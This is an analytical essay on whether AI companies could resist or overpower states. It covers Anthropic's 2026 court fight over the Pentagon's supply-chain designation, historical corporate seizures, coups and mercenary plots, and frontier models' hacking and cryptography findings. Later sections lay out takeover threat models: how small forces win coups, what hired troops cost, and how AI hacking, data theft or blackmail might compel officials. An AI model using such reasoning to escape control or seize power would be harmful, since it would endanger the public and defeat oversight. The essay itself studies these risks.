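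This is the government's best argument, and it doesn't depend on anyone at Anthropic being disloyal. An army that plans an operation around a system needs to know that the system will run, however good the supplier's motives. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

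The argument was stronger than the evidence for it. One of the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix it. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that he did not object to the overseas operation, though officials might still have reasonably worried about the next operation.

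Anthropic's best answer was that the department could have just stopped buying from it. Congress requires officials to consider less intrusive measures before they exclude a supplier, and Lin found no record that they had considered any. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer made this point and the government's lawyer replied that the department had to act quickly. That reply is hard to reconcile with the department's plan to keep using Claude for six months. It is more convincing for new contracts, because a delay would have made more military systems dependent on a supplier that officials no longer trusted.

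Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to the law blog Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. She read the 2018 act as a defence against people who subvert systems by deception. In her view it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that the majority's reading would make a risk of almost any supplier willing and able to enforce a licence term that the department thinks unreasonable. The act's use of "any person" where the older law had "an adversary" supports the majority, but its listing of "manipulate" with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" supports Henderson.

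The different definitions explain only part of the split. The courts also drew opposite conclusions about Hegseth's motives from much the same events. Lin gave most weight to what he and Trump had said at the time. The majority in Washington thought judges owe the department more deference on national security. It had already deferred in April, during the war with Iran, when it refused to suspend the designation. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the judges then weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime purchasing.

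### After the rulings

For now, the D.C. Circuit panel's ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, while Lin's order blocks Hegseth's boycott and Trump's ban across the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

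The government got much quicker results with export control law. In June 2026 it put export controls on two models Anthropic had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon reported that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic shut off access to both, as Masnick reported on the technology site Techdirt. The company was soon offering them again, and in November it announced a successor, Fable 5.2, for general use.

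Anthropic's two responses are consistent because it defied the government only as far as the law allowed. American law lets a company turn down a contract, so Anthropic could refuse Hegseth and ask a judge to protect it. Breaking export controls is a crime, enforced by police and punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and when the government used those controls in June, the company complied.

### When the American government takes over

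The United States has used soldiers against a company's leader within living memory. In April 1944 Sewell Avery, who ran the retailer Montgomery Ward, defied a wartime order to extend a union contract. President Roosevelt ordered the seizure of the company's Chicago plant, and when Avery refused to leave his office, two soldiers carried him out. The army seized more of the company's property that December. A district judge ruled the seizure illegal, but an appeals court reversed the ruling, and the government returned the last of the property only after the war.

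Eight years later, a court did stop a seizure. In April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a planned steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court held 6–3 that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power. Truman thought the decision was wrong but returned the mills the same day. The workers then went on strike for 53 days.

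The steel companies had no guards who could have kept the government out, but they didn't need them because they had a court order and a president who obeyed it. Avery had a stronger personality than most of the steel executives, but this didn't help him, because Congress had authorised wartime seizures and the courts did not protect him in time.

### Would an armed state tolerate a rival?

In March 2026 Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in his essay *Anthropic and Alignment* that Anthropic had misjudged its position. He argued that laws and rights matter only as far as someone has the power to enforce them. Amodei had compared the most advanced AI technology to nuclear weapons, and Thompson reasoned that no government would let a private company that had built nuclear weapons keep them and set the terms of their use. If AI becomes as powerful as Amodei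 expects, Thompson argued, the people with guns will not tolerate an independent power base built on it. He concluded that unless Anthropic accepted a subordinate place, the government would destroy it or remove its leader.

Thompson had some sympathy with Anthropic's worries about surveillance, but thought Congress should deal with them because Amodei, unlike the government, was not elected. The political scientists Ian Bremmer and Stephen Walt had already debated whether technology companies rival states. Thompson makes the narrower claim that if a company did become a rival, the state would not let it remain one.

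Many critics replied that law should settle such disputes. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treated Hegseth's campaign as bullying and as part of a wider pattern of official lawlessness. It argued that people should oppose this even if they have no sympathy for rich AI companies. Ball made a related argument about property, saying that a government may refuse to buy from a company, but that no business is safe if the government may also ruin a company for declining its terms. In Winters's terms, the rich gave up their private armies in exchange for the state's protection, and Hegseth's boycott would have broken that bargain.

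This reply doesn't answer much of Thompson's argument, because he was mainly predicting what armed governments do, and they often do things they shouldn't. A better objection is that he treats "the government" as a single actor. The president and his secretary of war wanted to punish Anthropic, but a federal judge, also part of the state, blocked the punishment within a month. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. Other officials kept working with the company. Congress wrote the supply chain laws and the Defense Production Act, and could narrow or widen any of them. A company facing a divided state has more options than the two Thompson gives.

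Judges have no troops either. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* in 1788 that courts have neither force nor will and depend on the executive to carry out their judgments. A company that beats the president in court still needs his officials to obey the ruling. They usually have reasons to do so: they care whether their own orders are legal, as Weber expected modern officials to, they may face punishment for contempt, and they need people to obey courts when the government wins. These reasons may not hold in a crisis that the president regards as a matter of national survival.

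Thompson's prediction is about that kind of crisis, and the events of 2026 are a poor test of it because Anthropic did not behave like a rival power. It offered to help with the transition to its replacement, sued when it thought the government had broken the law, and switched off its models when the government restricted them. The division within the state protected Anthropic because the company stayed within the law. If a company used AI that rivaled an army to resist a court order, judges and generals would probably side together against it.

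### Arrests and seizures abroad

Yukos had wealth and political influence, but it had no force of its own and no independent courts to protect it. It produced about a fifth of Russia's oil, and its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the richest man in the country. He funded opposition parties and criticised corruption in front of President Putin. In October 2003 armed agents stormed his plane while it was refuelling in Siberia and arrested him. He spent ten years in custody, until Putin pardoned him.

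The state broke up the company through tax claims. In December 2004 it auctioned Yukos's main production business to an unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft bought a few days later. Yukos had applied for bankruptcy protection in Houston, Texas, and a judge there ordered several banks and Gazprom, the state gas company, not to take part. The order led the western banks that were going to finance Gazprom's bid to withdraw, but the sale went ahead. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders more than $50 billion. The shareholders have tried to seize Russian assets through foreign courts ever since, and Russia has not paid. Foreign legal action did not stop the state from taking the oilfields or holding Khodorkovsky.

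The Chinese government needed much less visible force against Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. In October 2020 Ma criticised China's financial regulators and banks in a speech in Shanghai. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to begin. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. There is no good evidence that the police held him, but Chinese businesspeople knew this could happen. Three years earlier Chinese agents had taken the financier Xiao Jianhua from a hotel in Hong Kong, and a Shanghai court later sentenced him to 13 years in prison.

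More than a billion people used Ant's payment app, but that did not protect Ma. Ant restructured itself as regulators wanted rather than challenge them in court, and in 2023 Ma gave up control, cutting his share of the votes from more than half to about 6 percent. He kept most of his fortune, and in 2025 he sat in the front row when Xi Jinping met business leaders. Officials probably spared the company because they wanted to supervise its payment system rather than destroy it. They could have changed their minds at any time, and no court would have stopped them.

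France has also arrested the founder of a technology company, but a suspect there can expect a court to limit what the state does next. In August 2024 police detained Pavel Durov, who runs the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris. Investigators suspected him of complicity in crimes that users committed on the service, and of failing to answer lawful requests for information. After four days a judge released him on bail of €5 million but forbade him to leave the country. Judges relaxed the travel ban in 2025 and later lifted it, while the investigation continued.

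Telegram, which had over 900 million users and was based in Dubai, ran normally while its founder, Durov, was in custody. As in the earlier example of the warrant, arresting the chief executive did not give the state control of his company. But the state may still get what it wants. A month after the arrest, Telegram announced that it would respond to valid legal requests by giving the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules. Durov said that little had changed, but French investigators had complained for years that Telegram ignored them, so the arrest very likely contributed to this decision.

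Russia showed in 2021 that a state can also pressure a foreign company by threatening employees below its top leadership. Before that September's parliamentary election, allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny published an app that told voters which candidate was most likely to beat the ruling party. The authorities demanded that Apple and Google remove it. According to a Washington Post investigation published the following March, agents went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to have the app taken down or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, but the same agents came to her room and told her the deadline still applied. Apple's representative there had a similar experience. Both companies removed the app within hours, on the first day of voting.

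Apple and Google were together worth more than $4 trillion, and their headquarters, engineers and main data centres were beyond Russia's reach. American courts would have protected all of them, but none of that helped an employee in a Moscow hotel. The threat against her worked because the companies were too decent to let her go to prison over an app, so the agents didn't have to seize anything valuable. In the same year Russia passed a law requiring large foreign internet companies to open local offices, which gave the state more people to threaten.

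A company can respond by withdrawing its staff. In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge threatened to arrest the representative of X, Musk's social network, for disobeying orders to block accounts. X closed its Brazilian office. The judge then blocked the network nationwide and froze money belonging to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business. After about a month, X gave in, appointed a new representative and paid its fines. Google moved most of its staff out of Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and its Russian subsidiary went bankrupt when the authorities seized its bank account.

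Leaving is much harder for a company when the hostile government is its own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their leaders, most of their researchers and much of their computing in the United States. Their executives could fly out in a day, but the companies could not move their data centres, and the government could use export controls to stop them sending their models abroad.

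## How much force does it take to seize a government, and have companies hired it?

A company that can neither resist its government nor move away from it could, in theory, try to replace it. That would take force, though perhaps not much. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how AI might help a small group seize power, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, and a rich company could pay several battalions. But the soldiers in those coups already belonged to the army, an advantage that hired soldiers would lack.

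### What counts as a coup

The most widely used list of coups comes from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), in which the political scientists Powell and Thyne combined 14 earlier lists and checked the doubtful cases against news reports. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military, or by other "elites within the state apparatus", to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt counts even if nobody dies. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Powell and Thyne found 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227, about half, succeeded. They still update the list, and in August 2026 they provisionally added an attempt in Niger.

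The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* counts more broadly, listing 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, including 281 conspiracies. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression.

An AI company acting alone could not carry out a coup as Powell and Thyne define it, because its leaders are not part of the state. They count only attempts by people within the state, to distinguish coups from invasions, revolutions and civil wars. They excluded the 1979 overthrow of Idi Amin in Uganda because Tanzania's army carried it out. They included the 1953 overthrow of Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, because Iranians carried it out, even though it would probably not have happened without the CIA. A company could therefore sponsor a coup if it found officers or ministers willing to act. If it sent its own gunmen, Powell and Thyne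 would exclude the event, as they did with 18 attempts by foreign governments or mercenaries.

The coup datasets therefore can't show how often outsiders with hired fighters succeed. The nearest evidence concerns coups led by civilians. Eschenauer-Engler (2023), in *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises*, uses a dataset compiled with Bastian Herre that identifies the leaders of 452 coup attempts between 1950 and 2020. Serving soldiers led all but 35 of them. The civilians succeeded about half the time, but they were insiders too, because the list starts from Powell and Thyne's cases. One was the crown prince of Qatar, who took power from his father in 1995.

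### Why soldiers back the likely winner

*Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, tries to explain why some coups succeed and others fail. It draws on a database of attempts from 1950 to 2000 and on interviews with officers in Ghana who had taken part in coups or helped to defeat them. Earlier writers had compared coups either to battles, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or to elections, in which officers back the side they agree with. Singh rejected both comparisons, according to a review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017). Soldiers on both sides want to avoid a civil war, so they rarely fight to the end. Most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They had joined whichever side seemed more likely to win, to protect themselves and their men.

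Game theorists call this a coordination problem, because each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. As an invented example, suppose an officer gains 10 points by backing the winner and loses 100 by backing the loser, since that could mean prison or death. If he has no political preference, he should join the plotters whenever he thinks their chance of winning is above 50 percent. Now suppose he prefers the government enough that siding with it is worth 5 extra points to him, whoever wins. He should still join the plotters if he thinks their chance is above about 52 percent. His preference hardly affects his decision because the penalty for backing the loser is so much larger.

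An army can therefore abandon a government that most of its officers like. Tom Davidson, who worked on the Forethought report, explained how in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. A plotter with a tenth of the army may win if the remaining officers see nobody resisting and don't know that they all prefer the government. If they knew, they would resist together and the plotter would lose, because they outnumber his supporters.

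The same reasoning explains how plotters with plenty of troops can fail. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had far more force than their main opponent, Boris Yeltsin. But Yeltsin's supporters persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men and that soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days.

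Capturing politicians isn't enough either. In February 1981, about 200 armed members of Spain's Civil Guard held nearly the whole parliament and cabinet hostage overnight. One regional commander sent tanks into the streets in support. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and ordered the armed forces to defend the constitution, and the other commanders obeyed him. The guards surrendered the next day. A company's gunmen might have seized the parliament building too, but the army would have been even less likely to follow them.

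### Why rank matters so much

When a general announces that the army has changed sides, other officers have reason to believe it, since generals know one another and command most of the troops. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) compared success rates across 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Senior officers who also belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts, while other officers succeeded in 29 percent. Part of the gap may exist because generals are better able to wait for a good opportunity.

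In Eschenauer-Engler's data, coup attempts by junior officers have almost disappeared since the 1980s, and those by mid-ranking officers since the late 1990s. A company's head of security would have less standing with the army than any of these officers. If he announced that the army had changed sides, army officers could call their commanders and learn that it had not.

If coups depend on what soldiers believe about each other, as Singh's theory holds, an AI company that informs hundreds of millions of people might have an advantage, because it could try to mislead soldiers. Orbach's account of the failed coup in Turkey in 2016 suggests that this would be difficult. The plotters took over a television station and declared victory on air, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and every major opposition party condemned the coup. Orbach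 concluded that neither side in a modern country can expect to silence the other. A company would also need some real troops, because soldiers would soon notice if none appeared.

Orbach's other objection to Singh concerns loyalty. In July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and seize power. Both the plotters and their opponents assumed that the troops would not join the coup while Hitler was alive, so it failed once it was clear that he had survived. In February 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo and had some sympathy from their seniors, until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Orbach also complains that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, where loyalties of this kind may have been weaker.

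Changing the invented numbers can account for this objection. If siding with the government is worth 100 points to the officer instead of 5, he should join the plotters only if he thinks they have more than a 95 percent chance of winning. Davidson thinks American soldiers are very loyal to the constitution and expect the same of each other. If so, a small force would have great trouble convincing them that it was about to win. This obstacle would not apply to machines that simply followed orders, but armies still consist mostly of people.

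### Coups in rich democracies

Only 12 of the 457 coup attempts that Powell and Thyne recorded took place in Europe, and four of those succeeded. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh looked at a cluster of more recent coups, including those in Myanmar, Mali and Sudan. According to Inkstick Media (2022), he concluded that the countries shared a recent history of successful coups, low economic development, and governments that were neither very democratic nor very authoritarian. The United States, where most leading AI companies are based, has neither a recent history of successful coups nor low economic development. It is still generally considered a democracy, although Davidson notes that many observers think its president is weakening the limits on his power.

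In *Varieties of Coups D'état*, Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) found that poverty makes coups that replace a whole regime more likely, but not coups that replace only its leader. A company that tried to take over a democratic state would be trying to replace the regime, and would be doing so in a rich country.

South Korea is a recent case from a rich democracy, though Powell and Thyne would not count it as a coup attempt because the sitting president led it. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. He was their lawful commander, but many of them moved slowly and avoided violence. Lawmakers got into the building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. An AI company's leaders would start without his office or his authority over the troops.

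These records cover people inside the state, so they don't rule out success by outsiders. The best evidence about outsiders comes from the few people who have hired men to attack a government, or built a private army and turned it on the state.

### Honduras, 1911

Samuel Zemurray, who had made his money selling bananas in the American South, helped overthrow the government of Honduras. He was buying land there and wanted to import equipment without paying duty. But Honduras had huge foreign debts, and the US secretary of state, Philander Knox, was arranging for J.P. Morgan to refinance them. The deal would have given the bank a say over Honduran customs revenue, which threatened Zemurray's tax breaks. President Miguel Dávila supported the deal, so Zemurray backed Manuel Bonilla, an exiled former president.

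Zemurray paid for much of the expedition, including a ship, weapons and several American mercenaries. Lee Christmas, a former train driver who had fought for Bonilla before, led the mercenaries. Only a handful of men left New Orleans in December 1910. Hondurans joined them on the north coast, and the force probably numbered a few hundred when it captured the port of La Ceiba in January. Honduras had about half a million people, a small and badly equipped army, and far more debt than it could repay. Rebels with Nicaraguan help had driven Bonilla from office only four years earlier.

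The mercenaries did not have to capture the capital. The US Navy seized their ship, but American officials then brokered talks in which the two sides agreed on a provisional president. Bonilla won an election later in 1911. His government gave Zemurray land and tax exemptions, and arranged to repay what he had spent.

Zemurray got what he paid for, and his case is the best evidence that a businessman can buy a change of government. But he was supporting a politician who already had followers in Honduras and a plausible claim to rule it. A few American gunmen trying to make Zemurray himself president would have attracted far fewer Hondurans. He was also lucky that the United States, which could have crushed the revolt, chose to negotiate. An AI company fighting the American government would have no stronger neighbour to step in and broker a deal.

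The United Fruit Company, which Zemurray later ran, benefited from American power more directly. When Guatemala took some of the company's unused land in the early 1950s, the company lobbied Washington against President Jacobo Árbenz. In 1954 the CIA organised an invasion by about 480 Guatemalan exiles. The exiles fought poorly, but Guatemalan army officers feared that American troops would come next and made Árbenz resign. Historians disagree about how much the lobbying mattered, because the Eisenhower administration had its own fear of communism. The officers' decision fits Singh's theory well, since they gave in because they expected an American invasion, not because the exiles were winning.

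### Equatorial Guinea, 2004

In March 2004, Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer, tried to overthrow Teodoro Obiang, the president of Equatorial Guinea. Mann planned to replace him with Severo Moto, an opposition leader living in Spain. The country had recently become one of Africa's largest oil producers, and a new president could have rewarded the people who put him in power.

The known backers were private individuals rather than an established company, though the full list of investors never became public. Mann named Ely Calil, an oil trader in London, who denied funding a coup. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, pleaded guilty in South Africa to helping pay for a helicopter and was fined 3 million rand, then about $500,000. He said he had not known about the coup when he agreed to invest.

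Mann had about 70 men with him, mostly former South African soldiers, and about 15 others were waiting in Malabo, the capital. Equatorial Guinea had roughly half a million people and fewer than 2,000 soldiers, though Moroccan troops helped guard the president. On 7 March, Zimbabwean authorities arrested Mann and his men at Harare airport, where they had stopped to collect weapons, and Obiang's police soon arrested the men in Malabo. South African intelligence had discovered the plot and warned both governments. The British foreign secretary later admitted that his department had received a report of the plot in January. A court in Malabo sentenced Mann to 34 years in prison, but Obiang pardoned him in 2009.

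The plot failed before anyone fired a shot, so it is weak evidence about whether 85 men could have taken Malabo. They might have managed it. In 1978 Bob Denard, a French mercenary, took over the Comoros, a small group of islands in the Indian Ocean, with about 50 men. He too acted for a former president, who had lost power three years earlier. When Denard overthrew another Comorian president in 1995, France sent troops, and he surrendered within about a week.

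Mercenaries have therefore defeated very small states, especially when no stronger country intervened. The governments that oversee frontier AI companies are all far stronger than those states.

### The Wagner mutiny, 2023

The Wagner Group, a Russian company, was far stronger than Mann's team or Denard's. By 2023 it had tanks, artillery and air defences, and tens of thousands of men, many recruited from prisons, had fought for it in Ukraine. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had grown rich on government catering contracts. After Wagner's mutiny, President Putin said the state had fully funded the company, paying its fighters about 86 billion roubles ($1 billion) in the year to May 2023. Putin had an interest in making Wagner look like his own creation, but it plainly could not have fought in Ukraine without weapons, money and access to prisoners from the state.

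Prigozhin accused the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, of starving his men of ammunition. In June 2023 the ministry told all volunteer fighters to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's control over his men. On 24 June they occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, almost unopposed, while others drove towards Moscow. Prigozhin's forces shot down several military aircraft and killed the crews. He claimed to have 25,000 men, although British intelligence reportedly put the number at about 8,000. Russia's armed forces had more than a million people, but many of their best troops were in Ukraine.

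Prigozhin turned back that evening, when his column was, by his own account, about 200 kilometres from Moscow. The president of Belarus had brokered a deal under which Russia would drop the charges and Prigozhin would leave the country. Two months later, he and Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin, died when their plane crashed north of Moscow. Western officials suspected that the Kremlin had killed them.

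Prigozhin had said that he wanted to remove the army's leaders, not Putin, so this may have been a mutiny rather than a coup attempt. Few soldiers resisted him, and hardly any joined him. Putin called the mutiny treason on television, and General Sergei Surovikin, widely considered an ally of Prigozhin, recorded a video telling the fighters to stop. No senior commander sided with Wagner. If a few had, others might have followed, and Putin's hold on the army might have looked much weaker.

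It is hard to see how a technology company could do better than Wagner against a comparable state. Prigozhin had obtained thousands of experienced fighters by serving the government, which armed and fed them, and some officers shared his cause. Even so, he could advance only while the army hesitated, and he began to lose his force as soon as the government asked for it back.

### What an AI company could buy today

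Private military companies mostly guard sites, train soldiers and move supplies, though some also fight. In 1995 Sierra Leone's government hired a South African firm, Executive Outcomes, whose few hundred men drove rebels back from the capital and retook the main diamond fields. The contract cost about $35 million over 21 months. In 2010 the United Arab Emirates hired a company linked to Erik Prince, the founder of the American security firm Blackwater, to raise a battalion of 800 foreign soldiers. The New York Times reported a price of $529 million, or about $660,000 per soldier. At that rate a company could raise 10,000 soldiers for $6.6 billion, which the richest AI developers could afford.

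The American armed forces and police would vastly outnumber 10,000 foreign contractors. Singh's theory implies that a coup can still succeed against a much larger army if most of it does nothing. But that happens only when officers are unsure which side the others will take. Officers who see fellow soldiers in the streets may wonder whether their generals have changed sides, but if they see foreign contractors attacking Washington, they will think it is an invasion and expect every other officer to think so too.

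The law would let prosecutors act well before an attack. Besides the state bans on private military units, federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, for two or more people to conspire to overthrow the government by force. A law dating from 1794 also forbids launching military expeditions from American soil against countries at peace with the United States, and Zemurray's men risked prosecution under it. Recruiting abroad might avoid some police attention, but South Africa has restricted mercenary work since 1998, and the plotters in the Equatorial Guinea case faced charges under its law.

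These laws depend on officials who want to enforce them. In 2022 a jury convicted Stewart Rhodes, the founder of the Oath Keepers militia, of seditious conspiracy over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. A judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison, but President Trump commuted the sentence in January 2025. A company that helped a president stay in power illegally might also receive clemency from him, though one that tried to overthrow him could not expect it.

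Hiring thousands of fighters would also be very hard to hide. In May 2020 about 60 men, mostly Venezuelan deserters working with a small American security company, Silvercorp, tried to enter Venezuela by sea and capture President Nicolás Maduro. The Associated Press had published an article about the plot two days before, and Venezuelan forces killed or captured most of those who landed. An AI company would have to hide its preparations from its own employees, auditors and banks, and from intelligence agencies. A plot that needs fewer people is probably easier to hide. In July 2021 a group that included about 20 former Colombian soldiers, recruited through a security company in Florida, killed President Jovenel Moïse of Haiti in his home. But killing him did not put them in power, and the police caught most of the Colombians within days.

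The hired men might also have better options than fighting for the company. They would want to survive and collect their pay, and the state could offer them an amnesty or freeze the accounts used to pay them. If they deserted, the company could hardly enforce their contract in court. If they won, it would have no other force to control them, and its leaders would have to trust the hired commander not to turn on them. In the 1440s Milan, a rich city that had just become a republic, hired the mercenary captain Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. He changed sides, besieged Milan until it was starving, and became its duke in 1450.

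## Can hacking ability do the work of force?

A company that can't trust hired soldiers might turn to its own AI models. The strongest models can break into computer networks without human help, and the company wouldn't have to rely on a mercenary captain to use them. Hacking would be a substitute for force if it could compel a government or keep the police away from a chief executive.

### What the strongest models can do

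In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. Only selected organisations could use it, to find and fix flaws in their own software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

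By December the institute had built Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network that imitated a company doing sensitive commercial research, without deliberately adding any vulnerabilities. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models were told only to gain administrator control of the research computers. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

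Some of the test's conditions made it easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection software but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder. AISI turned off one of Windows' defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI disabled the models' safeguards too, but this matters little here because a company's leaders could do the same to their own models.

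The lack of defenders is a bigger reason for caution, because a bank that noticed an intruder would start disconnecting machines. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that in March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that attacks by AI models tended to be fairly easy to detect. But models have improved a lot since then.

Results on real products are less one-sided. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model's success rate on hard challenges was 39 percent, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the challenges in the top "elite" class. Many real targets are much easier to break into than the elite challenges. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic,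 OpenAI and Meta got into real outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* had described attacks that Mythos Preview helped to find, but none affected a system in use.

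Weaknesses in widely used cryptography could, at worst, let someone read private messages or impersonate a bank or a ministry. The companies did not say they could do either. Even so, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption rattled financial markets, and that the administration and the two companies coordinated their statements to calm the markets.

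Both companies told the US government before they told the public, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. This is good evidence that their leaders preferred to work with the government on this occasion. They also had practical reasons to do so. If officials had learned of the findings later, they might have reacted much as they did in June, when they put export controls on Anthropic's models. Secrecy might not have lasted long either, since two companies had found weaknesses separately and, according to the statement, American labs are not the only ones doing such research.

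This case doesn't show that a company has to tell the government about the weaknesses it finds. Unless American codebreakers already knew about these weaknesses, the government depended on the companies to report them. The companies say they did so "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so the public can't check how long either company kept its findings to itself. A less cooperative company might have kept quiet for months and used what it knew.

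### Disruption and theft without troops

Hackers can disrupt systems, steal secrets, extract concessions or take over someone else's armed machines. These abilities would each help in a different way to compel others, protect oneself or hold on to power.

Disruption from hacking alone rarely lasts. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within about six hours. Disruption is more useful to someone who already has an army. As Russia's invasion began in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, some of which Ukraine's forces relied on. An AI company would have no army to exploit the disruption, and if it disabled a police force's computers, officers could still take a paper warrant to the company's headquarters.

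Stolen secrets might protect a company's leaders better. A chief executive who could read prosecutors' messages would learn about a warrant in time to leave the country or destroy evidence. Blackmail could also compel individual officials. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years under eight presidents, and many historians think that politicians' fear of his files helped him keep the job.

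Hoover's position was lawful, though, and he had thousands of agents to collect secrets for him. A company that blackmailed a minister would have to trust her not to go to the police. It would also have to start again with her successor, and with every judge and legislator who could get in its way. AI could make searching stolen files for compromising material much easier, so a company might be able to blackmail many people at once. But each new target might report it, and the police would then have a reason to look for the others.

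Stealing a huge amount of data does not automatically bring influence either. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. There is no public evidence that the theft made any American official change a policy.

### How often hacking wins a concession

The best-known data on compellence by hacking come from the political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness. Their 2018 book examined 192 episodes between rival states and found that 5.7 percent led to an observable concession, according to a critical review, Newsome (2018), in *Cyber Strategy*. The researchers and their colleagues have since expanded the dataset to 433 incidents between 2000 and 2020. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* reports that concessions followed 2.8 percent of these incidents,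 down from 4.5 percent of the 266 in the previous version. Both percentages work out at about 12 concessions, so the added incidents seem to include almost none.

Newsome objected, fairly, that most of these operations were never meant to compel anyone. Of the 433 incidents, 61 percent were espionage, which is meant to go unnoticed. Only 10.7 percent, or about 46, were what the researchers call degradation, the most damaging kind of attack. Their book found that only costly and complex attacks of this kind tended to produce concessions. If all 12 concessions followed one of those 46 attacks, which is the most generous assumption, the success rate for serious attacks would be about a quarter, compared with 2.8 percent for all incidents.

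The data could also omit successes, because a government that gave in to a private threat would have good reason to hide it. Some cases are also hard to classify. In 2014 hackers working for North Korea attacked Sony Pictures to stop the release of a comedy about killing the country's leader. The researchers counted this as a failure, but Newsome pointed out that distributors gave in, and then Sony did, although Sony later released the film online. Cinema chains had dropped the film after the hackers threatened violence against audiences, so the threat of violence may have been more effective than the hacking.

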